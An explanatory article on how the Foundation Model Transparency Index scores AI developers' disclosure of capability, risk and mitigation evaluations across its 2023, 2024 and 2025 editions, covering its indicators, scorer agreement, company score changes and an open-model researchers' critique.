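# How transparency indices score AI developers on disclosing their evaluations

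## How a transparency index scores evaluation disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) grades developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models on what they tell the public. Researchers from Stanford University, the MIT Media Lab and Princeton University created it, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and have published three editions, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. In each edition they check every company against 100 yes-or-no questions, and a company's score is the number of yes answers. A minority of the questions concern evaluations, which test what a model can do (capability evaluations) or how much harm it could cause (risk evaluations). The rest cover matters such as training data, electricity use and terms of service.

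A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on an immense body of data, that other people adapt to many uses, often just by typing instructions to it. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 are examples. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) describes a market in which a small set of companies build the most prominent models, because training takes so much data and computing power, and thousands of others adapt them. The index scores the builders, which it calls "developers". Six of them appear in all three editions: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

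Before a model's release, nobody outside the company can test it unless the company gives them access. The public depends on what the developer writes down, most of which goes into a document published with the model. Companies call this document a model card, a system card or a technical report, and "model report" here covers all of these. A model report typically contains tables of test results, some account of the model's risks, and a description of mitigations, which are measures to reduce those risks, such as training the model to refuse certain requests.

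### What a developer can disclose about an evaluation

Suppose a developer announces that its new model scored 80% on a mathematics test. That score is hard to compare with anyone else's unless the reader also knows whether the model got one attempt at each question or thirty-two with the best answer counting, whether it could run code, and how the prompt worded the task. Choices like these make up elicitation, the effort a tester puts into drawing out a model's best performance. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which seemingly minor implementation details had an outsized effect on results.

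The developer can also release the questions, the prompts and the code that ran the test. Outsiders can then repeat the evaluation to check the reported result, which is what "external reproducibility" means in the index.

A company that tests its own product has an interest in the result. An outside organisation may have less of one, depending on who paid it, who chose the method and what it was free to publish. For the 2023 edition, Bommasani and colleagues defined a third party as an organisation "significantly or fully independent of the developer". They gave the point for third-party capability evaluation only if such an organisation had run the evaluation, the results were public, and the developer's own materials disclosed or referred to them.

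The index turns items like these into indicators, each of which is one question about disclosure with a short definition and notes on what earns the point. Under the 2023 indicator on evaluating capabilities, a developer earned the point if it had "rigorously evaluated" them and reported the results no later than the model's initial release. According to the notes, "rigorously" required only precise measurements of more than one capability, and standard broad benchmarks (public test sets that many developers use) would probably be enough. A table of benchmark scores published on launch day would normally earn the point, but under the literal definition, the same table published a month later would not.

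A developer earns the point for publishing a test, largely regardless of the test's quality and entirely regardless of how well the model did. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate this with wages. A developer that discloses paying its data workers one cent an hour earns the point for wages, while one that pays $20 an hour and doesn't disclose it earns none. Likewise, a company that publishes alarming results from tests of whether its model will help with fraud and cyberattacks earns the point for evaluating intentional harm. A company that tests more carefully and finds nothing alarming doesn't earn it unless it publishes the results.

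According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the index "intentionally does not focus on rating corporate responsibility" because its makers see disclosure as a first step that lets regulators and lawmakers decide what needs to change. For some indicators in that first edition, a company could earn the point by explaining why it would not disclose the information. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged the risk that companies may publish more without behaving any better, then use the published material to deflect scrutiny. A high score suggests that outsiders have more information for judging whether a model is safe, but it is not evidence of safety.

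### From indicators to a score

The procedure has kept the same outline through all three editions, though the details have moved a good deal.

The team drew the first edition's indicators from research on AI and from debates about older technologies such as social media, then settled the list with outside researchers. The 100 indicators fall into three domains. "Upstream" covers what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; "model" covers the model itself; and "downstream" covers its distribution and use. Nearly all the indicators about evaluation are in the model domain, which had 33 indicators in 2023 and 30 in 2025. Within each domain, related indicators form subdomains, such as Capabilities or Risks. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), the second edition, kept all 100 indicators to allow direct comparison of scores.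 Wan and colleagues rewrote most of them for the third edition.

Next the team chooses which companies to score. In 2023 it picked ten established firms for their influence and variety. For the later editions it asked a longer list of companies to cooperate. In 2024, 14 of 19 agreed, but in 2025 only 7 of 23 did, and the team added six others that it considered too significant to leave out.

The index scores each company on one flagship model. In 2023 the researchers chose it themselves, based on which model was most prominent or most capable. Since then, participating companies have named their own, with guidance from the team. A thorough report on a different model therefore doesn't count towards a company's score for evaluation disclosure, nor does a report published too late. In the first edition, OpenAI's flagship was GPT-4, and the researchers left out GPT-4V, which OpenAI released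 after they had finished their analysis.

In 2023 the researchers gathered information by searching public documents, in 2024 the companies wrote their own answers to the 100 indicators, and in 2025 the index used both methods. Since the second edition, the process has produced an FMTI transparency report for each company, a document written for the index that goes through the indicators one by one. It is different from a model report, which a developer publishes for its own reasons and in its own format.

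Two members of the team independently score each indicator for each company as 0 or 1. Bommasani and colleagues chose binary scoring in 2023 because a single sharp threshold leaves less room for subjective judgement. They acknowledged that a company that barely meets the threshold scores the same as one that far exceeds it, and that a company that just misses it scores the same as one that published nothing. They also said they scored generously in that edition, usually rounding up when a disclosure seemed to deserve half a point.

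How often do the two scorers agree? In 2023 they gave the same score in 85.2% of 1,000 cases. In 2024 the figure was 85.3%, with 206 differences in 1,400 cases, and in 2025 it was 89.4%, with 138 differences in 1,300. Raw agreement flatters any yes-or-no scheme, since two people tossing coins would match half the time. For the first edition the team therefore also reported Cohen's kappa, a statistic that strips out the agreement one would expect by chance:

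κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when scorers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The 2023 value was 0.67, which the team, following a common convention, described as substantial agreement. With observed agreement of 0.852, that value implies chance agreement of about 0.55. Scorers who filled in the form at random, with roughly the right proportion of ones and zeros, would therefore have matched on about 55 of every 100 indicators.

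These figures are respectable for scoring corporate documents against written criteria. But they measure only how consistent the scorers are, and two careful people can overlook the same footnote. They also cover all 100 indicators, including those on wages and licences, not just those on evaluations. When scorers differed in 2023, it was generally because one had missed a relevant passage or they had read a criterion differently. The two scorers discuss each difference and settle on one score. Even so, a gap of two or three points between companies probably shouldn't carry much weight, since in 2025 the scorers initially differed 138 times across 13 companies, or on about eleven indicators per company.

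The company then sees its scores and can respond. In 2023, companies had two business weeks to do so and could cite only information that was already public on September 15 of that year. Eight of the ten companies contested scores, nearly nine each on average, and gained an average of 1.25 points. In 2024, this stage became a dialogue by email and video call. Its effect was much larger by 2025, when companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators on average. The average score rose by 9.71 points between the first draft and the final version, and AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Companies can now use this stage to fill gaps in their disclosures as well as to contest mistakes, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on how much effort a company puts in.

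After that the team adds up the points.

### What one point is worth

The 2025 edition had four indicators in its Capabilities subdomain. Did the developer disclose:

- which capabilities it had specifically trained the model for in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves;
- capability evaluations, carried out before release and published with the model;
- the code and prompts needed to repeat those evaluations;
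- the train-test overlap, meaning the share of test items that had also appeared in the training data?

Take a company that meets the second of these and none of the others. It has one indicator out of four, so its Capabilities score is 25%. It has also earned one point out of 100 towards its total. Had it met all four, the subdomain score would have quadrupled and the total would have gone up by three points. (The 25% is a realistic case: Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI all received it in 2025.)

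Every indicator counts equally, so evaluation makes up a small part of the total score. In the 2025 list, nine indicators directly concern evaluations of capabilities, risks or mitigations: three under Capabilities, four under Risks and two under Model Mitigations. A developer could therefore fail all nine and still score 91 out of 100. The original list had fourteen such indicators, if one includes those on a model's limitations and trustworthiness.

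*Ratings and rankings* (2011), a paper on how indices of this kind combine their parts, describes the weights in an index that simply adds up points as "measures of substitutability". They set how much of one thing makes up for the lack of another. Equal weights on all 100 items therefore mean that any item can fully make up for the lack of any other, which is more exact than saying that all the items are equally important. In the 2025 edition, a developer can make up for withholding the code and prompts of a risk evaluation by publishing an organisation chart of the teams behind the model, an exchange that few people who worry about dangerous models would accept.

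There is still a decent case for equal weights. They are simple, anyone can check the sum, and any other weights would need a defence that many readers would reject. Bommasani and colleagues recognised in 2023 that weighting is a judgement call, and they analysed the results at several levels, down to single indicators, to avoid oversimplifying. For readers interested in evaluations, the subdomain percentages are more informative than the total.

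The Capabilities score is coarse. It is based on four indicators, so it can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The percentage also doesn't show which indicators a company met, so a developer that published twenty benchmark results and one that published only a list of the capabilities it trained for would both score 25%. If two researchers read a single indicator differently, their Capabilities scores can differ by 25 percentage points, while their total scores differ by one.

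## The 2023 edition: ten developers scored from public documents

For the first edition, Bommasani and colleagues read the public documents themselves and scored one model from each of ten companies: Meta's Llama 2, OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, Anthropic's Claude 2, Cohere's Command, AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2, Inflection's Inflection-1, Amazon's Titan Text, Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 2 and Hugging Face's BLOOMZ. Stable Diffusion 2 generates images and the other nine generate text. BLOOMZ came from BigScience, a year-long research collaboration that Hugging Face started and led, rather than from Hugging Face alone. Llama 2, Stable Diffusion 2 and BLOOMZ were "open" models, meaning that anyone could download their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The other seven were closed.

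Developers earned no points for information they gave customers or governments only in private. They had to state it in their documentation or explicitly point to it there. A company that wrote that it did not do what an indicator covered would generally still get the point, though the team found such statements exceedingly rare.

The average total was 37 out of 100. Fortune (2023) summarized the results as "everyone failed" and listed most of the totals: Meta 54, Hugging Face 53, OpenAI 48, Stability AI 47, Google 40, Anthropic 36 and Amazon 12, with the other three between the low 20s and the mid-30s. Amazon's Titan Text was still in private preview, which partly excuses its low total. Of the indicators, 82 were met by at least one company and 71 by more than one. Bommasani and colleagues took this as evidence that companies could disclose far more without serious damage to their business,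 since a competitor had usually disclosed the same information already.

### The fourteen evaluation indicators

The table gives shortened criteria for the fourteen evaluation indicators and lists the companies that met each one. "Unintentional harm" covers problems such as bias and toxic language, and "intentional harm" covers misuse such as fraud, cyberattacks and weapon design.

| Indicator | What earned the point | Companies that met it |
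|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: evaluation | Precise measurements of several capabilities, published by the model's release | 6: Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Inflection, Meta, OpenAI |
| Capabilities: external reproducibility | Enough detail for outsiders to repeat several of the evaluations | 5: Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, OpenAI |
| Capabilities: third-party evaluation | Public results from an independent organisation, which the developer's own materials disclose or mention | 3: AI21 Labs, Cohere, OpenAI |
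| Limitations: third-party evaluation | Outsiders could evaluate the model's limitations, whether or not anyone had | 9: all but Inflection |
| Unintentional harm: evaluation | Precise measurements of several such risks, published by release | 2: Google, Meta |
| Unintentional harm: external reproducibility | Enough detail to repeat several of the evaluations | 2: Google, Meta |
| Intentional harm: evaluation | Precise measurements of several such risks, published by release | 0 |
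| Intentional harm: external reproducibility | Enough detail to repeat several of the evaluations | 1: OpenAI |
| Risks: third-party evaluation | As for capabilities, but with some room for a good reason to withhold part of the evaluation | 4: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Cohere, OpenAI |
| Mitigations: evaluation | Precise measurements for several mitigations, with no deadline | 4: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI |
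| Mitigations: external reproducibility | Enough detail to repeat several of the evaluations, usually including a comparison with some baseline | 0 |
| Mitigations: third-party evaluation | Outsiders could evaluate the mitigations, whether or not anyone had | 0 |
| Trustworthiness: evaluation | A clear evaluation of, for example, the model's reliability or explainability, with no deadline | 3: AI21 Labs, Cohere, OpenAI |
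| Trustworthiness: external reproducibility | Enough detail to repeat at least one evaluation | 2: AI21 Labs, Cohere |

Two further indicators have "evaluation" in their names, but they concern how long a model takes to run and how much computing that uses.

The requirements for external reproducibility were fairly low. A developer had to publish the test data, or describe it well enough for an outsider to build a reasonable substitute, and describe the procedure well enough for people to resolve any discrepancy. But the team assumed that evaluations on standard benchmarks were reproducible enough, so a score on a well-known public test would pass even if the company never published its prompts or said how many attempts the model had. The five points under capabilities therefore probably overstate how many companies' results an outsider could have checked. Mitigations were the only area where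 the notes didn't include this assumption, and no developer got the reproducibility point there.

"Third-party evaluation" also had two meanings. For capabilities and risks, an outside organisation had to have carried out an evaluation, but for limitations and mitigations it was enough that one could. A model met the limitations indicator if the public could query it under terms that didn't forbid testing its limitations, even if no one had run a test. The nine points awarded for that indicator are therefore very weak evidence of disclosure.

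### Capabilities disclosed, safety tests mostly not

The ten companies earned 41 of a possible 140 points on these fourteen indicators, or 29%. Without the limitations indicator, they earned 32 of 130, or 25%, well below their 37% on the index as a whole.

Most of what the companies disclosed was about capabilities. Nine described their model's capabilities, eight demonstrated them with examples, six published evaluations, five published evaluations the team considered reproducible, and three could cite an outside evaluation. Fewer companies provided the kinds of evidence that were harder to produce. Bommasani and colleagues assumed that most or all of the ten ran capability evaluations internally. They suggested that some missed the points because they gave too little detail, tested only one capability or kept the results private, perhaps for fear of looking worse than competitors.

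Disclosure dropped off much earlier for risks. Six companies described their models' risks, but only Google and Meta published precise measurements of unintentional harms, and none did so for intentional harms. Seven companies described their mitigations and four published evaluations of them, but none gave enough detail to repeat those evaluations. The model domain had four indicators that no company met, and three of them concerned intentional harm or mitigations. Bommasani and colleagues worried that people who read a lot about what a model can do, and little about its risks, would trust it too much. The worry seems justified, because a reader in 2023 could compare several of these models on general ability but had almost no published numbers on whether they would help someone commit fraud.

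The criterion for intentional harm required precise measurements of several such risks by the date of release. A company that had tested for misuse and written at length about its findings would still have scored zero if it gave no numbers.

A few of the scores are puzzling. OpenAI got the point for reproducible evaluations of intentional harm but not the point for evaluating intentional harm. The most likely explanation is a clause in the notes that let a developer earn the reproducibility point by justifying why outsiders couldn't repeat its tests. Nine companies passed the third-party indicator for limitations and none passed the one for mitigations, although the two have nearly the same wording. Perhaps the team thought that outsiders can't judge a mitigation without a version of the model that lacks it, but it doesn't explain the difference in its discussion of the results. In the paper's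 summary, the team also credited two developers with demonstrating their models' limitations, while in its table and analysis it credited only Cohere. The summary of the journal version, *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), still gives the figure as two.

The overall ranking was a poor guide to which companies reported their evaluations. OpenAI earned the most evaluation points, 8 of the 14, followed by Google and Meta with 6 each, then Anthropic, Cohere and AI21 Labs with 5 each. Hugging Face, second overall, had 3. Stability AI, fourth overall, had 1, as did Amazon and Inflection. Open developers owed their high totals largely to the upstream domain, where they met 53% of the indicators on average, compared with 9% for closed developers.

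Unusually, AI21 Labs and Cohere scored 5 without earning the point for evaluating their own models' capabilities. Both earned points for third-party evaluations, and for reproducible trustworthiness evaluations because they used HELM, a public suite of language-model tests by Percy Liang and others. Liang also co-wrote the index.

### The critique from open-model researchers

Eight days after the launch, Lambert, Gyges, Biderman and Skowron (2023) published *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, which argued that the index measured how well a company documents a commercial product rather than how open a model is to inspection. All four disclosed that they had worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions that had. They rescored the model at 87, compared with the index's 53. A revised version of the article on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group that releases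 open models, lowered their score to 85.

Much of the gap comes from questions that suit a company selling access to a model better than a research project giving one away. BLOOMZ lost points because Hugging Face didn't report how many people the model affected or which market sectors used it. Hugging Face couldn't know this about a model that anyone can download, and Lambert and colleagues thought that monitoring users to find out would betray them. BLOOMZ also lost points for lacking a statement of who may use it and how it may behave, although the critics thought its licence covered both. They counted more than ten questions that didn't apply to a freely released research model.

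They also accused the index team of overlooking documents. For instance, BLOOMZ got no point for disclosing who owned the hardware that trained it, and the critics replied that this was in the BLOOMZ paper, which the documentation linked to. If so, BLOOMZ should have received the point under the team's own rule. Part of the dispute is about which model the documents describe. BLOOMZ is a modified version of an earlier BigScience model, BLOOM, and the critics wanted the index to score BLOOM, which had been the project's showcase for transparency. Bommasani and colleagues held that documentation of BLOOM doesn't automatically apply to BLOOMZ. For example, BigScience had documented BLOOM's environmental impact in detail but had not disclosed the further impact of turning it into BLOOMZ.

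The critics also made mistakes. In the first version, they complained that BLOOMZ had lost points for not disclosing the wages and locations of the people who worked on its data, but it received both points in the published scores. They also wrote that the index did not reward the release of weights, although one indicator, "full external model access", does. In the revised version, they dropped the wages complaint and apologised for overlooking the access indicator.

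The criticism that the index rewards paperwork is stronger. GPT-4 got half the points for both Methods and Model Basics, although OpenAI had openly refused to describe how it built the model. Its three points for Model Basics were for disclosing the kinds of input the model takes, disclosing the kinds of output it produces, and having a central document about it. Lambert and colleagues called the index "mostly pay-to-win" because a company with enough staff could write something for every item on the checklist. They extended this criticism to risks, comparing a developer that writes fifty pages about possible harms to a gun company that hands out pamphlets on firearm injuries.

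The comparison is a good criticism of the indicator for describing risks, which a company could meet with any clear list of more than one risk. It is a weaker criticism of the indicators for evaluating risks, because a measured rate of toxic answers is a fact about the particular model, and somebody can check it if the company has also released the test.

### Testing the objections against the indicators

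Several of the critics' objections were about evaluation directly, and the wording of the indicators supports some of them better than others.

They objected to the two trustworthiness indicators because the field had no agreed way to evaluate trustworthiness. Of the two references the index gave, one was a policy paper from 2020 and the other, they said, was newer than every model scored, though it came out in June 2023, before Llama 2 and Claude 2. The index's wording mostly supports their objection. The notes suggest evaluating robustness, reliability, uncertainty, calibration, causality, and interpretability or explainability, and a clear evaluation of the model's trustworthiness earned the point. Calibration is whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, which has little to do with whether anyone can explain its answers, so two companies could both earn the point with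 evaluations that had nothing in common.

The critics also complained of double counting. They saw the three indicators on limitations (description, demonstration and third-party evaluation) as levels of a single question, which would give that question three times its proper weight. If they were levels, fewer companies should pass each successive one, but the numbers were eight, one and nine, and AI21 Labs and Amazon passed third-party evaluation without passing description. The third-party evaluation indicator instead duplicates "black box external model access", which was for letting outsiders query the model. The same nine companies met both, so in practice the index gave two points for the same fact.

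The critics' other example, unintentional harm, was stronger. The same two companies earned both the point for evaluating it and the point for reproducibility. The team presumed standard benchmarks to be reproducible, so a company that earned the first point had to do little more to earn the second.

Their objection to the indicator on detecting machine-generated content fails because, according to the notes, a developer could also earn the point by reporting that it had no such mechanism. They wrote that no working method existed for text models and feared that companies would oversell useless ones to get the point. Only Stability AI scored, although one sentence would have been enough.

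### What the index team answered

The team doesn't seem to have published a point-by-point rebuttal, but it did reply briefly to a commenter named Nathan, presumably Lambert, under its launch post on the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. He thought it a fundamental flaw that Llama 2 and BLOOMZ scored so close to GPT-4. The team replied that he was "exactly right" about details of the training process and the model, where open developers did far better, but that it had wanted "a more expansive view of transparency".

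Two more of the team's answers survive as quotations in the revised critique on EleutherAI's blog. The team said it would award points on user data to a developer that disclosed that it neither stores nor sells any. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to disclaim in advance everything that someone might ask about. The team also said that releasing a model's weights helped a developer on six indicators. The critics found that GPT-4 had five of the six, although OpenAI has never released its weights. They were right, and this is probably their best point. Releasing the weights gives outsiders more power to test a model than almost anything else a developer can do, but it put a developer only one point ahead of OpenAI on those indicators.

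The two sides were on friendlier terms than the critique suggests. Bommasani and colleagues had thanked Biderman, among many others, for discussions that informed the index. Lambert wrote that Shayne Longpre, one of the index's authors, had privately acknowledged that the method had flaws and that the team had preferred to do something about transparency rather than wait. The team behind the 2025 edition later thanked Lambert for reviewing its indicators.

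## The 2024 edition: developers write their own reports

Bommasani and colleagues had said in 2023 that they would adjust the indicators as the field changed, but they kept all 100 for the second edition six months later. They did change how they collected the information, asking each company to submit a report on its own practices. A company could cite documents it had already published, and it could also earn points for newly disclosed facts, as long as it approved the report for release.

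According to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the average score rose from 37 to 58 and the top score from 54 to 85. Of the 100 indicators, 96 were met by at least one company, up from 82.

The format came from *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, a proposal published in February 2024. It was modeled on the transparency reports of internet and telecommunications companies, more than 85 of which had published them, according to the digital rights group Access Now. Under the proposal, AI developers would regularly publish a report with a fixed structure, so that readers could find everything in one place and compare companies item by item. The G7 and the White House had already called for transparency reports in their voluntary codes for AI companies, and the proposal specified their contents using the index's 100 indicators.

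### What a company had to write

Each entry in a report gives the question, the company's answer, any references, and the score. One indicator is whether the company discloses how much data went into building the model, to one significant figure. For its Jurassic-2 model, AI21 Labs answered "A corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one). The company got the point, and the references line in Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024) lists the index itself as the place of disclosure. OpenAI got no point for this indicator. Its entry in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024) reads "Not disclosed", and the justification quotes the company's explanation that it was withholding such details because of, among other things, "the competitive landscape".

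AI21's six-word answer is useful because anyone estimating how much computing power went into Jurassic-2 needs the token count it gives. They have to trust AI21's figure, since an outsider can't count the tokens in a private dataset.

### Where the 21 points came from

The 2024 average covers a different group of companies from the 2023 one. Cohere and Inflection dropped out, and Adept, Aleph Alpha, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and Writer joined. Comparing the eight developers that appeared in both editions is fairer. The last column gives their 2023 evaluation scores, out of fourteen.

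| Company | Model in 2023 | Model in 2024 | 2023 total | 2024 total | Gain | Evaluation points, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | Jurassic-2 | 25 | 75 | 50 | 5 |
| Hugging Face | BLOOMZ | StarCoder | 53 | 85 | 32 | 3 |
| Amazon | Titan Text | Titan Text Express | 12 | 41 | 29 | 1 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | Claude 3 | 36 | 51 | 15 | 5 |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Video Diffusion | 47 | 58 | 11 | 1 |
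| Google | PaLM 2 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 40 | 47 | 7 | 6 |
| Meta | Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 54 | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 48 | 49 | 1 | 8 |

The eight developers scored in both years averaged about 39 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, so the change in which developers were scored accounts for only about two points of the 21-point rise in the overall average.

The rise was uneven, though. AI21 Labs, Hugging Face and Amazon account for 111 of the 151 points the eight companies gained. OpenAI, Meta and Google, which had three of the most widely used models, together gained 14.

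Part of Hugging Face's gain probably comes from a change of model. The first edition scored BLOOMZ, while the 2024 edition scored StarCoder, a code-writing model from BigCode, an open research collaboration that Hugging Face ran with the software company ServiceNow. BigCode had released StarCoder in May 2023, months before the first edition came out. If the index team had chosen it over BLOOMZ then, Hugging Face would presumably have started from a higher score.

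AI21 Labs is a clearer example because it entered the same model, Jurassic-2, both times. Its score tripled, which required no changes to the model, only more written disclosure.

The 14 companies' reports contained new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. If every new disclosure scored a point, the average score without them would have been about 41, barely above the 39 that the eight returning companies had averaged six months earlier. Some of the new information probably didn't meet the criteria, so the average without it would probably have been a little higher. Either way, most of the rise came from facts that companies first published through the index. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new information accounted for about half of their points.

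For AI21 Labs that means roughly 37 points, which leaves about 13 points of its 50-point gain unexplained. The company may have published some of the information behind those points elsewhere between the two editions. Some may already have been public in 2023, when the team had to find it without help. Critics of the first edition had complained that the team missed public information, and a company that fills in its own report can supply the link.

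The team contacted 19 companies, and the average also leaves out the five that refused to take part. If those five had scored 37, the previous year's average, the 2024 average would have been about 52, still a large improvement.

### How much of the gain concerned evaluation

At least four developers gave new information on each of 26 indicators, according to Prithvi Iyer's Tech Policy Press article *The Foundation Model Transparency Index: What Changed in 6 Months?* (2024). Those indicators mostly concerned computing power and the people who label and write training data. Developers also made many new disclosures about usage policies. Stanford CRFM highlighted computing power, energy and synthetic data (training data that a model generated) as topics on which at least four companies had disclosed something new.

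The 2023 scores also limit how much of each company's gain could have come from evaluation. AI21 Labs already had 5 of the fourteen evaluation points in 2023, so it could have added at most nine, and at least 41 of its 50 new points came from elsewhere. By the same calculation, at least 21 of Hugging Face's 32 new points and 16 of Amazon's 29 came from elsewhere. Across the three companies, that is at least 78 of 111 new points, even if each company went on to earn every available evaluation point.

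Three of the fourteen indicators covered evaluations of mitigations, and Stanford CRFM listed "how effective companies' guardrails are" among the areas with "no real headway". In 2023, the ten companies had earned only 4 of a possible 30 points on those three indicators.

Some evaluation points were also hard to gain because the criteria set a deadline. A company can disclose the size of its training data at any time, but the 2023 criteria for evaluating capabilities, unintentional harm and intentional harm required the developer to publish results by the model's initial release. AI21 Labs had missed all three for Jurassic-2. If these criteria are read literally, nothing the company disclosed in 2024 could earn those three points, so it could gain at most six points on evaluation rather than nine.

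Companies could earn other evaluation points more easily by writing a report. They could earn the reproducibility points by explaining how they had run their tests, and points for third-party evaluation of capabilities by citing an outside study that their own documents had never mentioned. These disclosures are useful, especially an account of how a test was run, which helps readers interpret a result they already have. But they don't add a new measurement of what the model does.

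Companies with a new flagship model could still meet the release deadline. Google, for example, had replaced PaLM 2 with Gemini 1.0 Ultra. In 2023 it had missed eight of the fourteen evaluation points, including both for intentional harm and both for trustworthiness. Its total score rose by seven points, including any gains for new disclosures about data, labour, computing power and use. So unless it lost points on other subjects, Google still missed at least one evaluation point. It probably missed more, given the lack of progress on mitigations across the industry.

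OpenAI, which had reported the most on evaluation in 2023, gained one point on the entire index in 2024. The companies that gained the most had all started with less evaluation reporting than OpenAI, and most of their new disclosures covered other topics.

### Real disclosure or a well-filled form

Scores may have risen because the public ranking embarrassed or encouraged companies into releasing information they would otherwise have kept private. Another possible explanation is that the team gave companies the scoring criteria and let them revise their answers until they met them.

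Facts like AI21's figure of 1.2 trillion tokens for Jurassic-2 are good evidence of real disclosure. The model had been on the market for about a year, and AI21 gave the number when the index team asked for it. All 14 companies disclosed something new. Wan and colleagues reported in 2025 that companies had also set up internal transparency processes in order to take part. This is the index team's account of its own influence, but anyone can read the new facts in the public reports.

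AI21 Labs gave a different reason for its rise, writing that companies "have been asking all LLM providers for greater transparency and we listened" (LLM means large language model). It then told readers that its score of 75 was well above those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The two explanations are compatible, because customers may well have asked for transparency and the index gave the company a score it could advertise to them. Regulation may also have contributed, since lawmakers in the European Union and the US Congress were working on transparency requirements for the same kind of model.

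The form-filling explanation rests partly on the scoring rules. The 2023 rules generally gave a company the point for stating that it did not do what an indicator covered, and a questionnaire with 100 entries prompts for such a statement every time. Such a statement tells the public something but requires very little of the company. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (2024), as the team first titled its paper on this edition, acknowledges that the scoring was generous and that companies chose their own models and could game the index.

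Another problem is that the companies' reports and scores are in the Foundation Model Transparency Index repository and on Stanford's website, but someone deciding whether to use Jurassic-2 would be more likely to look at AI21's own documentation. The February proposal had asked developers to publish reports periodically, and Stanford CRFM recommended one for every major model. A company that answered 100 questions once, because researchers asked, was not yet publishing reports regularly.

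The index as a whole seems to have done more than reward form-filling, because companies published facts about data and computing power that outsiders had wanted and couldn't get. A questionnaire works well for collecting such facts but much less well for collecting evaluations, because a company can only report a test that it has run. The indicator for evaluating mitigations had no release deadline, so any company that had measured how well its safeguards worked could have reported the results and earned the point. Companies that were willing to reveal new information on nearly 17 other subjects mostly didn't do so, either because they had no such measurements or because they preferred not to show them.

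## The 2025 edition: stricter questions about evaluation

In the first two editions, a company could earn the reproducibility points by describing its tests well enough, and the index team presumed that results on standard benchmarks were reproducible anyway. Wan and colleagues tried to prevent this in the third edition. They kept nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 from earlier editions and wrote 55 new ones. This still seems to be the latest edition. Bommasani and colleagues' website for the index linked to no later one in July 2026, although Wan and colleagues published their paper in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that year.

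### What the new questions ask for

The team wanted to stop giving points for disclosures that helped nobody. Under the old capabilities criteria, a company could earn points with a description as broad as "text generation". It now has to list the capabilities it specifically targeted in post-training.

Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* prints the full criteria next to IBM's answers. To meet the criterion for reproducible capability evaluations, a developer must release open-source code and prompts that let outsiders reproduce all the results it reported. This code can differ from what the developer ran internally. The same rule applies to evaluations of risks and of mitigations.

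The indicator for train-test overlap is new. If a model was trained on the test questions, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability, and the reader has no way to tell. A developer gets credit only if it reports the overlap for every capability evaluation it publishes and explains how it measured the overlap, for instance by searching the training data for strings of words from the test.

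For risks, the team merged the old questions on intentional harm, unintentional harm, limitations and trustworthiness into a single set. This addresses some of the 2023 complaints about double counting, as well as the complaint that nobody knew how to evaluate trustworthiness. A company lists the risks it considered, and earns the evaluation point if it had published precise results for most of them by the model's release. Because the company writes the list, it largely decides which risks it has to test.

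Two indicators cover tests run by outside organisations. For testing before release, a company could previously cite an outside organisation's public results. Now it must name the organisation, give the terms of the work (above all who controls publication) and disclose any payments. The index team's model answer describes an arrangement with METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, in which METR decides whether to publish and what, the developer sees the results first, and neither pays the other. A company bound by a non-disclosure agreement must still name every tester but can leave out terms it isn't free to reveal.

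This is an improvement, but the criteria no longer require companies to disclose the findings. A company could earn the point by describing the contract without disclosing what the evaluation found.

The other indicator on testers covers how many parties the company has contracted to evaluate risks, before or after release, and whether they are non-profits, businesses, government bodies or individual contractors.

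The company must publish risk results from both before and after it applied mitigations. In the example answer, a model complies with 56% of attempts to get help with cyberattacks before mitigation and 10% afterwards. A reader who sees only the 10% can't tell whether the safeguards reduced the risk or it was already low.

Several of these indicators also give the point to a company that reports having nothing to disclose. A company can earn it by stating that nobody outside the company tested the model before release, that it has no contracts with risk evaluators, or that it doesn't mitigate risk in this way. These admissions are useful to the public, but a point for outside testing doesn't always mean that any took place.

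### The thirteen companies

Stanford CRFM (2025) lists thirteen companies with one flagship model each. AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer wrote their own answers. The index team used public documents to write the answers for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new to the index. All the models produce text except Midjourney's, which generates images. AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta released their flagship models' weights.

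The companies that didn't take part included Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Cohere. Wan and colleagues report some of the reasons without naming the companies that gave them. One company said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, though the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

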